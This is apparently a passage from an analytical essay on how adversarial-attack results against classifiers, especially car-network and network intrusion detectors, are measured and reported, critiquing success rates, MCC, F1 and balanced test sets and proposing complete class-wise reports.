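Network attacks are usually far rarer than harmless traffic, unlike the classes in CIFAR-10, which have equal numbers of test images. An intrusion detector, which labels each message or connection as benign or malicious, can therefore miss every attack of one kind and lose almost no accuracy.

An intrusion detector can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags as malicious (1 minus the recall of the benign class). Its missed-attack rate is the share of malicious inputs that it labels benign (1 minus the recall of the malicious class). An attacker may want to raise either rate, because missed attacks let intrusions through and many false alarms make people stop trusting the detector.

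### Two success rates on a car's internal network

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests both on the Controller Area Network (CAN), which carries short messages called frames between a car's electronic units. It uses recordings from a real car with six types of attack. Of the 1,551,508 frames, 49,663 (3.2%) are malicious.

Hossain and Moriano trained a decision tree, three methods that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost) and a small neural network. Each detector takes as input only the eight data bytes of a single frame. The evasion attacks shift each byte by at most 1 or at most 5, on a scale of 0 to 255. One of them, FGSM, takes a single gradient step, like the attack on the chest X-rays, and PGD takes several. Decision trees have no gradients, so Hossain and Moriano computed the changes using a neural network and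 gave the same altered frames to the trees.

With malicious as the positive class, they report two attack success rates:

success rate for false alarms = FP / (TN + FP), over perturbed benign frames

success rate for missed attacks = FN / (TP + FN), over perturbed malicious frames

These are the false positive rate and the missed-attack rate under attack. They count all errors, including frames that the detector got wrong before anyone altered them, so a reader needs the clean rates as well. The table gives missed-attack rates for two of the detectors, first without an attack and then under PGD with changes of up to 5. (The clean rates and the numbers of perturbed frames follow from the published counts.)

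| Attack type | Malicious frames | Perturbed malicious frames | Extra trees, clean → PGD | Neural network, clean → PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 1,061 of 88,968 | 627 | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 4.1% |
| False coolant temperature | 88 of 58,020 | 6 | 30.7% → 66.7% | 100% → 100% |
| False speed | 17,221 of 537,437 | about 14,800 | 3.4% → 19.2% | 24.5% → 21.3% |
| Reverse light off | 10,605 of 190,962 | about 6,400 | 43.3% → 99.7% | 63.1% → 85.6% |
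| Reverse light on | 15,195 of 495,216 | about 15,200 | 1.8% → 50.3% | 11.0% → 45.5% |

The comparison is approximate because the clean counts appear to cover all recorded frames, including those used in training, while the attacked counts often cover fewer. This may be why the neural network seems to improve slightly on false speed frames under attack.

The sixth attack type isn't in the table because none of its perturbed malicious frames was a valid CAN frame, so none reached the detectors. Hossain and Moriano write that this type produces no false negatives, but with no malicious frames to classify, its false negative rate is undefined (0/0) rather than 0%.

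### Eighty-eight coolant frames

Hossain and Moriano conclude that gradient-based attacks "fully compromise" the neural network in specific scenarios. The success rate against it reaches 100% for only one attack type, false coolant temperature, and that figure comes from just six perturbed frames. The network had already missed all 88 frames of that type before any gradient-based attack, so its recall on them could not fall further.

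Accuracy barely reflects this. Missing all 88 frames lowers accuracy by 0.15 points on the 58,020 frames of the coolant recordings. The network raised no false alarms there, so its clean accuracy was 99.85%. On the merged data, missing the same 88 frames lowers accuracy by less than 0.01 points. Hossain and Moriano argue that because the detectors perform well on clean data, any decline under attack is due to the attack. That is reasonable for the overall scores, but it doesn't hold for every attack type.

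The results for reverse-light-off frames have a similar problem. The four tree-based detectors missed 43% to 44% of these frames without an attack and 44% to 45% under FGSM, yet the paper describes all the detectors as vulnerable on this class because success rates exceed 43%. PGD did serious damage, with the extra trees detector missing nearly every perturbed frame.

The paper concludes that extra trees is the most robust detector, but under the stronger PGD attack the ranking depends on how the miss rates are averaged. Over all perturbed malicious frames, extra trees missed about 46% and the neural network about 42%. The macro average over the five attack types reverses the order, with 47% for extra trees and 51% for the network. This reversal is due entirely to the six coolant frames, without which the macro averages are 42% and 39%. With changes of at most 1, extra trees has the lower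 miss rate over all frames (26% against 30%). It also detected much more than the network before the attacks, so it lost far more of its detections to the stronger attack.

The attacks' success rate for false alarms never exceeds 1.8%, and Hossain and Moriano call the detectors robust in this respect, but a small percentage of benign traffic can still be a large number of alarms. On the reverse-light-on recordings, PGD raised the decision tree's false positive rate from 0.4% to 1.4%, or 4,497 false alarms, while the tree detected only 762 of the perturbed malicious frames. If both results occurred together, about one alarm in seven would be real.

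(Some of the missed frames may no longer be harmful. A changed byte can change what the frame tells the car to do, and Hossain and Moriano don't claim that a malicious frame stays malicious after the perturbation.)

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

For a score that takes both errors into account, Hossain and Moriano use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

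It is the ordinary correlation between the true and the predicted labels when benign is 0 and malicious is 1. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. Rearranging the formula shows what it rewards:

MCC² = (recall − false positive rate) × (precision − share of malicious inputs among those labelled benign)

A detector therefore needs both high recall and high precision on the malicious class for a high MCC. On the clean test set of 465,453 frames, the decision tree and the neural network compare as follows:

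| Detector | False positive rate | Missed-attack rate | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.21% | 11.2% | 99.4% | 0.908 |
| Neural network | 0.09% | 25.4% | 99.1% | 0.845 |

The network misses more than twice as many attacks, which lowers its accuracy by 0.3 points and its MCC by 0.06. Labelling every frame benign would give an accuracy of 96.8% and an MCC of 0/0, which software commonly reports as 0.

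On the coolant recordings alone, the neural network has an accuracy of 99.85% but a clean MCC of 0, so MCC shows the failure there. The overall MCC of 0.845 doesn't, because coolant frames are only 0.2% of all malicious frames. MCC accounts for an imbalance between benign and malicious inputs, but not for one between kinds of attack.

The paper's MCC values under attack are hard to interpret. Hossain and Moriano counted false alarms on a set of benign frames and missed attacks on a separate set of malicious frames, but computed MCC on a joint set. For the decision tree on reverse-light-on frames, the counts under the weaker FGSM attack would give an MCC of about 0.93, but the paper reports 0.117. A confusion matrix for the joint set would show which errors account for the difference.

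### Three tests and two rankings

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared two detectors of network attacks, XGBoost and RoBERTa. XGBoost combines 100 decision trees, while RoBERTa is a language model that they trained further on connection records written out as text. The records come from two networks, one set up in Australia and one in Canada. Attacks make up 3.98% of the Australian traffic, but Atif and Ali drew equal numbers of benign and malicious connections for training and testing.

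Their evasion attack moves the numbers that describe a malicious connection towards those of the average benign one:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

Here x is the original connection, μ is the benign average, and ε is the fraction of the distance from x to μ that the attack covers. The attack changes 23 of the 29 features and keeps the results plausible, for example by rounding packet counts to whole numbers. Atif and Ali left the 15,000 benign test connections unaltered, so the false positive rate stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa at every attack strength.

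They list F1 for the malicious class at each strength but not the missed-attack rate. With equal numbers of benign and malicious connections, F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + false positive rate), and therefore

recall = F1 × (1 + false positive rate) / (2 − F1)

This gives the missed-attack rates in the table:

| ε | XGBoost F1 | XGBoost missed attacks | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
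| 0 | 0.997 | 0.1% | 0.994 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.972 | 4.9% | 0.970 | 5.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.970 | 5.3% | 0.980 | 3.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.692 | 46.8% | 0.955 | 7.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.619 | 54.9% | 0.968 | 5.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.741 | 40.8% | 0.955 | 7.8% |
| 0.40 | 0.820 | 30.1% | 0.888 | 19.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.772 | 36.8% | 0.945 | 9.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.655 | 51.0% | 0.925 | 13.3% |

Without an attack, the two detectors, RoBERTa and XGBoost, are nearly equal. At an attack strength of ε = 0.5, RoBERTa leads by 17 points of F1, but the lead depends heavily on the strength. It is 1 point at 0.1, 35 points at 0.2 and 7 points at 0.4, and at 0.05 XGBoost is marginally ahead. A paper that tested a single strength could have reported almost any of these gaps. The damage to XGBoost also doesn't grow steadily as the attack gets stronger. Atif and Ali suggest that each tree switches its answer abruptly when a feature crosses a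 threshold, so a larger change can undo part of the effect of a smaller one.

At full attack strength (ε = 1), XGBoost's F1 is 0 and RoBERTa's is 0.996. Atif and Ali rightly draw no conclusion from this, because all 15,000 malicious connections become identical at that strength, so each classifier makes a single decision that is counted 15,000 times. For ε up to 0.5, there are 8,350 distinct connections, so the effective support is still smaller than 15,000.

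The detectors' ranking changes on an unfamiliar network. When trained on the Australian traffic and tested on the Canadian, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.81 and RoBERTa 0.66. On this evidence, RoBERTa is preferable if attackers are expected to disguise their traffic, and XGBoost if the detector will be moved to another network.

RoBERTa's advantage under attack is large, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once for each network and used part of the test data to choose which version to keep. The attack is also simple and ignores how either detector works. They call the results an upper bound on robustness because a real attacker may be unable to make some of the changes. But impossible changes would make a detector look less robust than it is, which suggests a lower bound instead. A better-designed attack could still do more damage to either detector.

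### A detector that flags everything

On the Canadian network, RoBERTa flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 benign connections, a false positive rate of 0.78. Nobody had altered the traffic, so this is distribution shift (the test data differ from the training data), not a successful attack on the classifier. RoBERTa and XGBoost both detected 87% of attacks, but XGBoost's false positive rate was 0.27.

An F1 of 0.66 may look mediocre but usable. A detector that flags every connection has a recall of 1 and, on balanced data, a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is

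2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

RoBERTa's F1 was therefore slightly below that of a detector that flags every input. In general, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of attacks. If 3.98% of inputs were attacks, that F1 would be 0.08. Balanced accuracy shows the problem directly, because flagging everything always scores 50%, and RoBERTa scored 55%.

If the test set contains only malicious inputs, a detector that flags everything has perfect precision and recall under any evasion attack, so it looks robust. Atif and Ali therefore recommend keeping benign traffic in the test set and reporting the false positive rate. In their own evasion test, this rate shows that RoBERTa's high scores did not come from indiscriminate flagging.

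When trained on the Canadian traffic and tested on the Australian traffic, both detectors failed in the opposite way, missing more than 96% of attacks. Balanced accuracy was again close to 50%.

### Precision and the share of attacks

In the evasion test, XGBoost's recall fell from 99.9% to 45.1% at ε = 0.2, but its precision only from 0.994 to 0.988. One reason is that the attack created no new false alarms. The other is the balanced test set. Among N inputs with a share π of attacks, a detector correctly flags π × recall × N attacks and wrongly flags (1 − π) × false positive rate × N benign inputs. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

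precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Suppose that the false positive rate is 1% and an attack lowers recall from 90% to 50%:

| | Balanced, recall 90% → 50% | 3.98% attacks, recall 90% → 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.989 → 0.980 | 0.79 → 0.67 |
| F1 (malicious class) | 0.94 → 0.66 | 0.84 → 0.57 |
| MCC | 0.89 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.57 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.94 → 0.73 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
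| Accuracy | 94.5% → 74.5% | 98.6% → 97.0% |

On the balanced set, the detector raises 90 correct alarms for every false one before the attack on the classifier and 50 after it, so precision stays close to 1. When attacks make up 3.98% of the traffic, the ratio falls from 3.7 to 2.1. The relative drop is the same, but an analyst would notice it in this traffic.

Precision for a single rare class also falls as the amount of benign traffic grows. *ST-GAT* (Parkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that was not itself under attack on 1,855 short stretches of traffic, 36 of which belonged to an attack type called infiltration. The detector found 33 of the 36 and mistook 11 of the 1,367 benign stretches for infiltration, so its precision was 75%. With ten times as much benign traffic and the same error rates, there would be 110 false alarms and the precision would be 23%.

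### Why weighted F1 stays near 1

Weighted F1 barely changes in the last example with 3.98% attacks, because the benign class has 96% of the weight and its F1 is still 0.98. As attacks get rarer, weighted F1 approaches 1 however many of them the detector misses.

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, provide an extreme case. They left two families of attack out of the training data and tested on 159 attacks from those families, together with 182,177 benign connections. One of their detectors, LightGBM, missed all 159 and had a weighted F1 of 0.9984. Labelling everything benign would have scored 0.9987. (This is distribution shift too, since the attacks were new to the detector but nobody had disguised them.)

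They also added random noise to the test data, which is closer to an evasion attack. On a data set with 93% benign traffic, the strongest noise lowered one model's detection rate from 98.9% to 79.0%, so it missed about one attack in five instead of one in a hundred. Its weighted F1 fell only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Weighted F1 can also hide differences between kinds of attack. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) compared nine detectors on data with 13 classes, where 88.5% of the test cases were benign. Six of the nine had a weighted F1 between 0.997 and 0.999, but their macro F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. None of the nine could reliably detect infiltration, which had only four training examples. Moczkodan and Ragab report weighted F1 but say they don't rely on it, because it is close to 1 for almost every model.

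The area under the curve (AUC), which the credit-risk study used, doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it also doesn't reflect the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. When Bouke and colleagues trained a detector on four days of traffic and ran it on the fifth, AUC was 0.84 and the detection rate was 8%. The detector gave most attacks higher scores than most benign connections, but nearly all the attacks scored too low to trigger an alarm.

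### Balanced test sets

Atif and Ali had good reason to balance their test sets, because attacks make up 3.98% of the traffic on one network and 11.95% on the other. With those shares, precision and F1 would differ between the two networks even if the detector's error rates were identical. On balanced sets, a change in F1 must come from a change in those error rates. Balancing also prevents a detector from getting high accuracy by labelling everything benign.

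Balancing the classes means that precision and F1 no longer describe what an operator would see. Atif and Ali acknowledge this and advise using their precision figures only to compare models, but balancing can distort comparisons too. Without an attack, XGBoost and RoBERTa have F1 scores of 0.997 and 0.994, which they call a statistical tie. If the error rates stayed the same and 3.98% of the traffic were malicious, the scores would be about 0.94 and 0.91. RoBERTa raises roughly 40% more false alarms than XGBoost, which hardly affects F1 until benign traffic greatly outnumbers attacks.

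The effect is larger on the Canadian network. With attacks at their original 11.95%, RoBERTa's precision would be 13% instead of 53%, and XGBoost's would be 30% instead of 76%, so seven out of ten XGBoost alarms would be false.

Discarding benign traffic also makes the false positive rate less certain, and this rate matters most when attacks are rare. For XGBoost's 0.57% on 15,000 benign connections, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45% to 0.69% if the connections are independent. If 3.98% of connections are attacks, precision is 0.90 at the low end of that interval and 0.86 at the high end. The Australian data contain about 2.3 million benign connections, so the benign test set could have been much larger. RoBERTa processes only around a hundred connections per second, which is a practical reason for a small sample. But the evasion attack leaves benign connections unchanged,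 so the detector would have to process a larger set only once.

Even when a test set has equal amounts of benign and malicious traffic, missing a rare kind of attack barely lowers accuracy. If Hossain and Moriano had tested on equal numbers of benign and malicious frames, with the attack types in their original proportions, the coolant frames would have been 0.09% of the test set, and missing all of them would have lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

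## Existing guidance and a complete report

Readers can work out how many attacks Atif and Ali's detectors missed only because the paper gives false positive rates and class sizes alongside F1. Little guidance calls for these figures. Documents on attacks mostly call for accuracy before and after the attack, without results by class. The main standard for measuring classifiers calls for class counts but doesn't cover attacks.

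### Guidance on testing against attacks

The shortest of these documents is heart-library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a page in the documentation of HEART, a software library for attacking image models. For classifiers, it makes accuracy the main metric, starting with clean accuracy, and lists the false positive rate as optional. It also asks evaluators to show how performance changes with attack effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries. It doesn't mention per-class results, supports or uncertainty, but for object detectors it lists separate metrics for objects that disappear, objects detected where none exist and objects that are misclassified.

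The page distinguishes robust accuracy, measured on all inputs, from adversarial accuracy, measured only on inputs that the model got right before the attack. This makes the denominator clear, but the page then suggests comparing both figures with clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR) and should always be compared with 100%. For TextAttack's 200 film reviews, clean accuracy was 78.5%, robust accuracy 14.5% and adversarial accuracy 18.5% (29 of 157). An attack that did nothing would leave adversarial accuracy at 100%, which is 21.5 points above clean accuracy, so comparing the two would suggest that the attack had improved the classifier.

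Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give much more detailed advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Their checklist includes clean accuracy, all attack settings, a curve of ASR against perturbation size, and a precise account of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It does not include results by class, supports or intervals. They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

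Several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend would also improve class-wise figures. One is to verify that a larger perturbation limit always makes the attack more successful. Atif and Ali's attack on XGBoost fails this check, because the detector missed 55% of attacks at a strength of 0.2 and only 30% at 0.4. An attacker who can move a connection 40% of the way towards the benign average can also stop at 20%, so the figure for 0.4 understates the danger. Carlini and colleagues also advise against relying on the fast gradient sign attack alone, because it is not a strong test. Gabriel and Yusuf used an attack of this kind on chest X-rays, so a stronger one within the same limit would probably lower the recalls further.

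When evaluators have several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose both attacks in the invented example are evasion attacks. Each leaves an accuracy of 80%, but the classifier gets every B and C input wrong under attack 1 and 136 of the 800 A inputs wrong under attack 2. An attacker who chose the better attack for each input would reduce accuracy to 66.4% (664 of 1,000 inputs).

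The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences, most recently as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the taxonomy, results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because the papers use different assumptions and methods. Its section on evaluation recommends testing a defence on several attributes at once, such as accuracy and robustness, and plotting the results together, but it doesn't list what a paper should report.

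### The ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification for classifiers in general, comes closest to requiring class-wise results. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) has the same text.

The specification tells evaluators not to compare models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. They must state the number and distribution of test samples and why they chose a particular average. They should also give counts of true and false positives, and either report significance tests or say they ran none. The specification calls the majority baseline useful for interpreting a score.

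Its own worked example omits that baseline. The example has 436 inputs of class A, 4,305 of class B and 223 of class C, with an accuracy of 85.92%. Always predicting B would give 86.72%. The example also lists a macro "accuracy" of 90.61%, which is the average of the one-versus-rest accuracies, although the main text says that per-class accuracy is equivalent to recall. (Its confusion matrices have predicted classes in rows.)

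The specification also describes a measure that could reveal a collapse, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and the true class shares:

D = Σᵢ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Tᵢ)

Pᵢ is the share of predictions that go to class i, and Tᵢ is the share of test inputs that belong to it. D is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. In the invented example, D is 0.0001 without an attack, 0.22 after attack 1 and 0.03 after attack 2, so it distinguishes two attacks that leave the classifier with the same accuracy. But D doesn't show which class gained predictions, and it would stay at 0 if an attack made the classifier mistake equal numbers of inputs from two classes for each other.

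ISO and IEC confirmed the specification in 2025 and are preparing its replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. They registered the draft on 29 May 2026, according to their project entry.

The table shows what the four documents ask evaluators to publish.

| Document | Clean accuracy | Class-wise results | Support | Uncertainty |
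|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart-library | Yes | No (false positive rate optional) | No | No |
| Carlini and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Implied by the plot | No | No | No |
| Bureau of Indian Standards (ISO/IEC text) | Only if classes are balanced, for comparing models | Counts of true and false positives | Yes | Significance tests, or a note that there were none |

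Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) describe ten common mistakes in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* and check 30 papers for them. One is the base-rate fallacy, assuming that a low false positive rate means few false alarms even when harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. They recommend precision and recall for evaluating detectors of a rare class, which amounts to class-wise reporting for two classes. This part of their advice concerns how well a detector works, not how to report an attack on it.

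### What common software prints

The classification report in scikit-learn contains much of what a reader needs. It prints precision, recall, F1 and support for each class, followed by accuracy, the macro average and the weighted average. Vyas and colleagues' skin-lesion results have this layout, so a reader can reconstruct them. The scikit-learn report leaves out the confusion matrix, the number of predictions of each class and any intervals. Large classes also need more than the default two decimals, because a recall of 0.83 on 1,000 inputs could mean anything from about 825 to 835 correct answers.

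The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library of attacks and defences, returns the altered inputs, and users do most of the scoring themselves. For an untargeted attack, its *compute_success* function calculates the fooling ratio, and a paper that reports this as an ASR should state that it is the fooling ratio. Users can get per-class figures by running scikit-learn's classification report once on the predictions for the original inputs and once on those for the altered inputs.

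TextAttack prints how many attacks succeeded, failed or were unnecessary because the classifier was already wrong, along with the attack success rate and the accuracy before and after the attack. It doesn't print per-class figures, but it can save every text with its true label and the predictions before and after the attack. A user can compute the per-class figures from that file in a few lines of code.

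### Choosing a metric and giving the reason

Software defaults are a poor reason for choosing a metric. Opitz recommends choosing one by its mathematical properties and explaining the choice. Of the 42 competition papers he reviewed, only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their metric. He compares metrics on five properties:

| Property | Meaning | Metrics that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A correct prediction never lowers the score and an error never raises it | Accuracy, macro recall, macro precision, both kinds of macro F1 |
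| Class sensitivity | The effect of a prediction can depend on the classes involved | All except accuracy |
| Class decomposability | The score is an unweighted mean of class scores | Macro recall, macro precision, averaged F1 |
| Prevalence invariance | The score stays the same if class sizes change but error rates don't | Macro recall |
| Chance correction | Guessing has a known maximum score that doesn't depend on class sizes | All except accuracy and weighted F1 |

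Monotonicity is particularly useful in attack reports because an attack that only turns right answers into wrong ones can't raise a monotonic score. Weighted F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) don't guarantee this.

Macro recall has all five properties, so it is a reasonable main score when classes differ in size. But none of the properties requires a score to change when errors move from one wrong class to another, so an attack report still has to name the dominant class separately.

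Opitz also gives a practical reason to print recall for each class. If error rates stay the same, someone with unlabelled data can use recall to estimate precision in a new setting:

precision ≈ recall × expected share of the class / share of predictions that go to the class

After attack 2, class C has a recall of 62%. If an operator expected 1% of inputs to be C and saw the classifier label 5% as C, precision would be about 12%. The published precision of 32% would not apply, because it depends on the test set's class sizes.

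### Objections to class-wise tables

One objection to a complete report is that a table of 1,000 classes doesn't fit in a paper. A short list could instead give overall accuracy, the five classes with the lowest recall, and the dominant class with the number of inputs wrongly assigned to it. This would be more informative about a collapse than the variance between classes, which Opitz suggests reporting when there are many. If one class has a recall of 100% and the other 999 have 0%, the standard deviation is only about three points.

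The full confusion matrix can go in a data file. A better option is a file with one line per test input, giving its true class and the predictions before and after the attack. For the ImageNet validation set, that is 50,000 lines. Readers can build both confusion matrices from this file and see which inputs' predictions changed, which the two matrices alone don't show.

A more serious objection is that testing more classes gives an evaluator more chances to find damage that isn't there. If an attack has no effect and an evaluator runs an independent test at the 5% level for each of ten classes, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 classes it is over 99%.

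The ISO/IEC specification describes a correction. The evaluator sorts the p-values of the m classes from smallest to largest (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attack had no effect). They compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stop at the first one that is too large. (The specification calls this the Bonferroni correction, but statisticians usually call it Holm's method.)

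The correction makes it harder to establish real damage to a small class. Evaluators can avoid this problem by naming the classes that matter, such as melanoma or pedestrians, before they run the attack. A single class named in advance needs only one test at the 5% level. Leaving small classes out of the table is a worse solution, because a wide interval at least shows readers that the test set was too small to settle the question.

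Developers and leaderboard maintainers also need to rank models. A single figure is fine if the table next to it shows the worst class. Alternatively, they can take the plot that Vassilev and colleagues recommend and discard every model that another model beats on both axes. With average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack as the axes, this leaves three of the eleven CIFAR-10 methods that Zhao and colleagues compared: RSLAD, CFA and ABSLD. CFA remains only because its average is 0.12 points higher than ABSLD's, a difference well within sampling error. Choosing between RSLAD and ABSLD means deciding whether a gain of 5.5 points on the worst class is worth a loss of one point on average. A single ranking would hide that decision from readers. Opitz similarly suggests naming several winners when there is no strong case for one metric.

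### A complete report for the three-class example

The report below covers both attacks on the invented classifier. It adds a made-up setup and made-up counts of the inputs for which the classifier's answer changed between right and wrong under attack 2, chosen to fit the earlier matrices.

Both attacks are untargeted evasion attacks by someone with full access to the model. Each adds one fixed pattern to every test image and changes no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker computed the patterns on 2,000 separate images and had one attempt per test image. The evaluators trained the classifier five times with different random seeds and computed new patterns for each run. The tables show results from the run with the median accuracy under attack 2.

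| | Clean | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 91.5% (90–93) | 80.0% (77–82) | 80.0% (77–82) | How many of these inputs does the classifier get right? |
| Majority baseline | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | How many would it get right by always answering "A"? |
| Macro recall | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.72 | How well does it do if every class counts equally? |
| Lowest class recall | 70% (C) | 0% (B and C) | 62% (C) | Has it lost a class? |
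| ASR, among the 915 inputs right before | | 16.9% (155) | 14.4% (132) | How often does the attack overturn a right answer? |
| Share of predictions in the top class | 79.4% (A) | 100% (A) | 70.6% (A) | Has it collapsed? |
| Dominant class, with errors received | B (35 of 85) | A (200 of 200) | B (93 of 200) | Where do the wrong answers go? |

The last two rows differ for attack 2. The classifier still predicts A most often, because most inputs are A, but more of its wrong predictions are B.

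The class table for attack 2 gives 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. Arrows lead from the clean figure to the attacked one.

| Class (support) | Recall, % | Precision, % | Times predicted | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (800) | 95 (93–96) → 83 (80–85) | 96 (94–97) → 94 (92–96) | 794 → 706 | 104 | 8 |
| B (150) | 80 (73–86) → 70 (62–77) | 77 (70–83) → 53 (46–60) | 155 → 198 | 21 | 6 |
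| C (50) | 70 (56–81) → 62 (48–74) | 69 (55–80) → 32 (24–42) | 51 → 96 | 7 | 3 |

Recall matters to someone whose input belongs to class C, and precision matters to someone who receives the answer "C". Support is the number of inputs used to calculate recall. The number of predictions for each label shows whether the classifier uses that label more often, and for C this number almost doubled.

The last two columns give the success rate for each class. Attack 2 overturned 7 of the 35 correct answers in class C (20%) and 104 of the 760 in class A (14%). This doesn't establish that C is more vulnerable, because the confidence interval for 7 out of 35 runs from 10% to 36%.

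The same columns can be used to test whether each class's recall really fell. An exact version of McNemar's test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of 0.34 for C, 0.006 for B and less than 0.001 for A. After Holm's correction for multiple tests, the falls for A and B are significant and the fall for C isn't. The fall in C's precision is much clearer, since the intervals before and after the attack don't overlap. A report that gave only recall would leave out this stronger evidence of damage to C.

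For attack 1, the class table would show recalls of 100%, 0% and 0%. It should show the precision of B and C as 0/0, next to a count of zero predictions, instead of whatever value the software substitutes.

The intervals apply to one trained model. Over the five runs, accuracy under attack 2 ranged from 78.6% to 81.3% and recall for C from 54% to 68%, so retraining the classifier could change the result for C by more than the attack did.

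Retraining a model changes some of its answers even without poisoning, so evaluators reporting on a poisoning attack should also compare pairs of clean models and report how many answers change from right to wrong between them. They should also report the number and share of altered training examples in each class.
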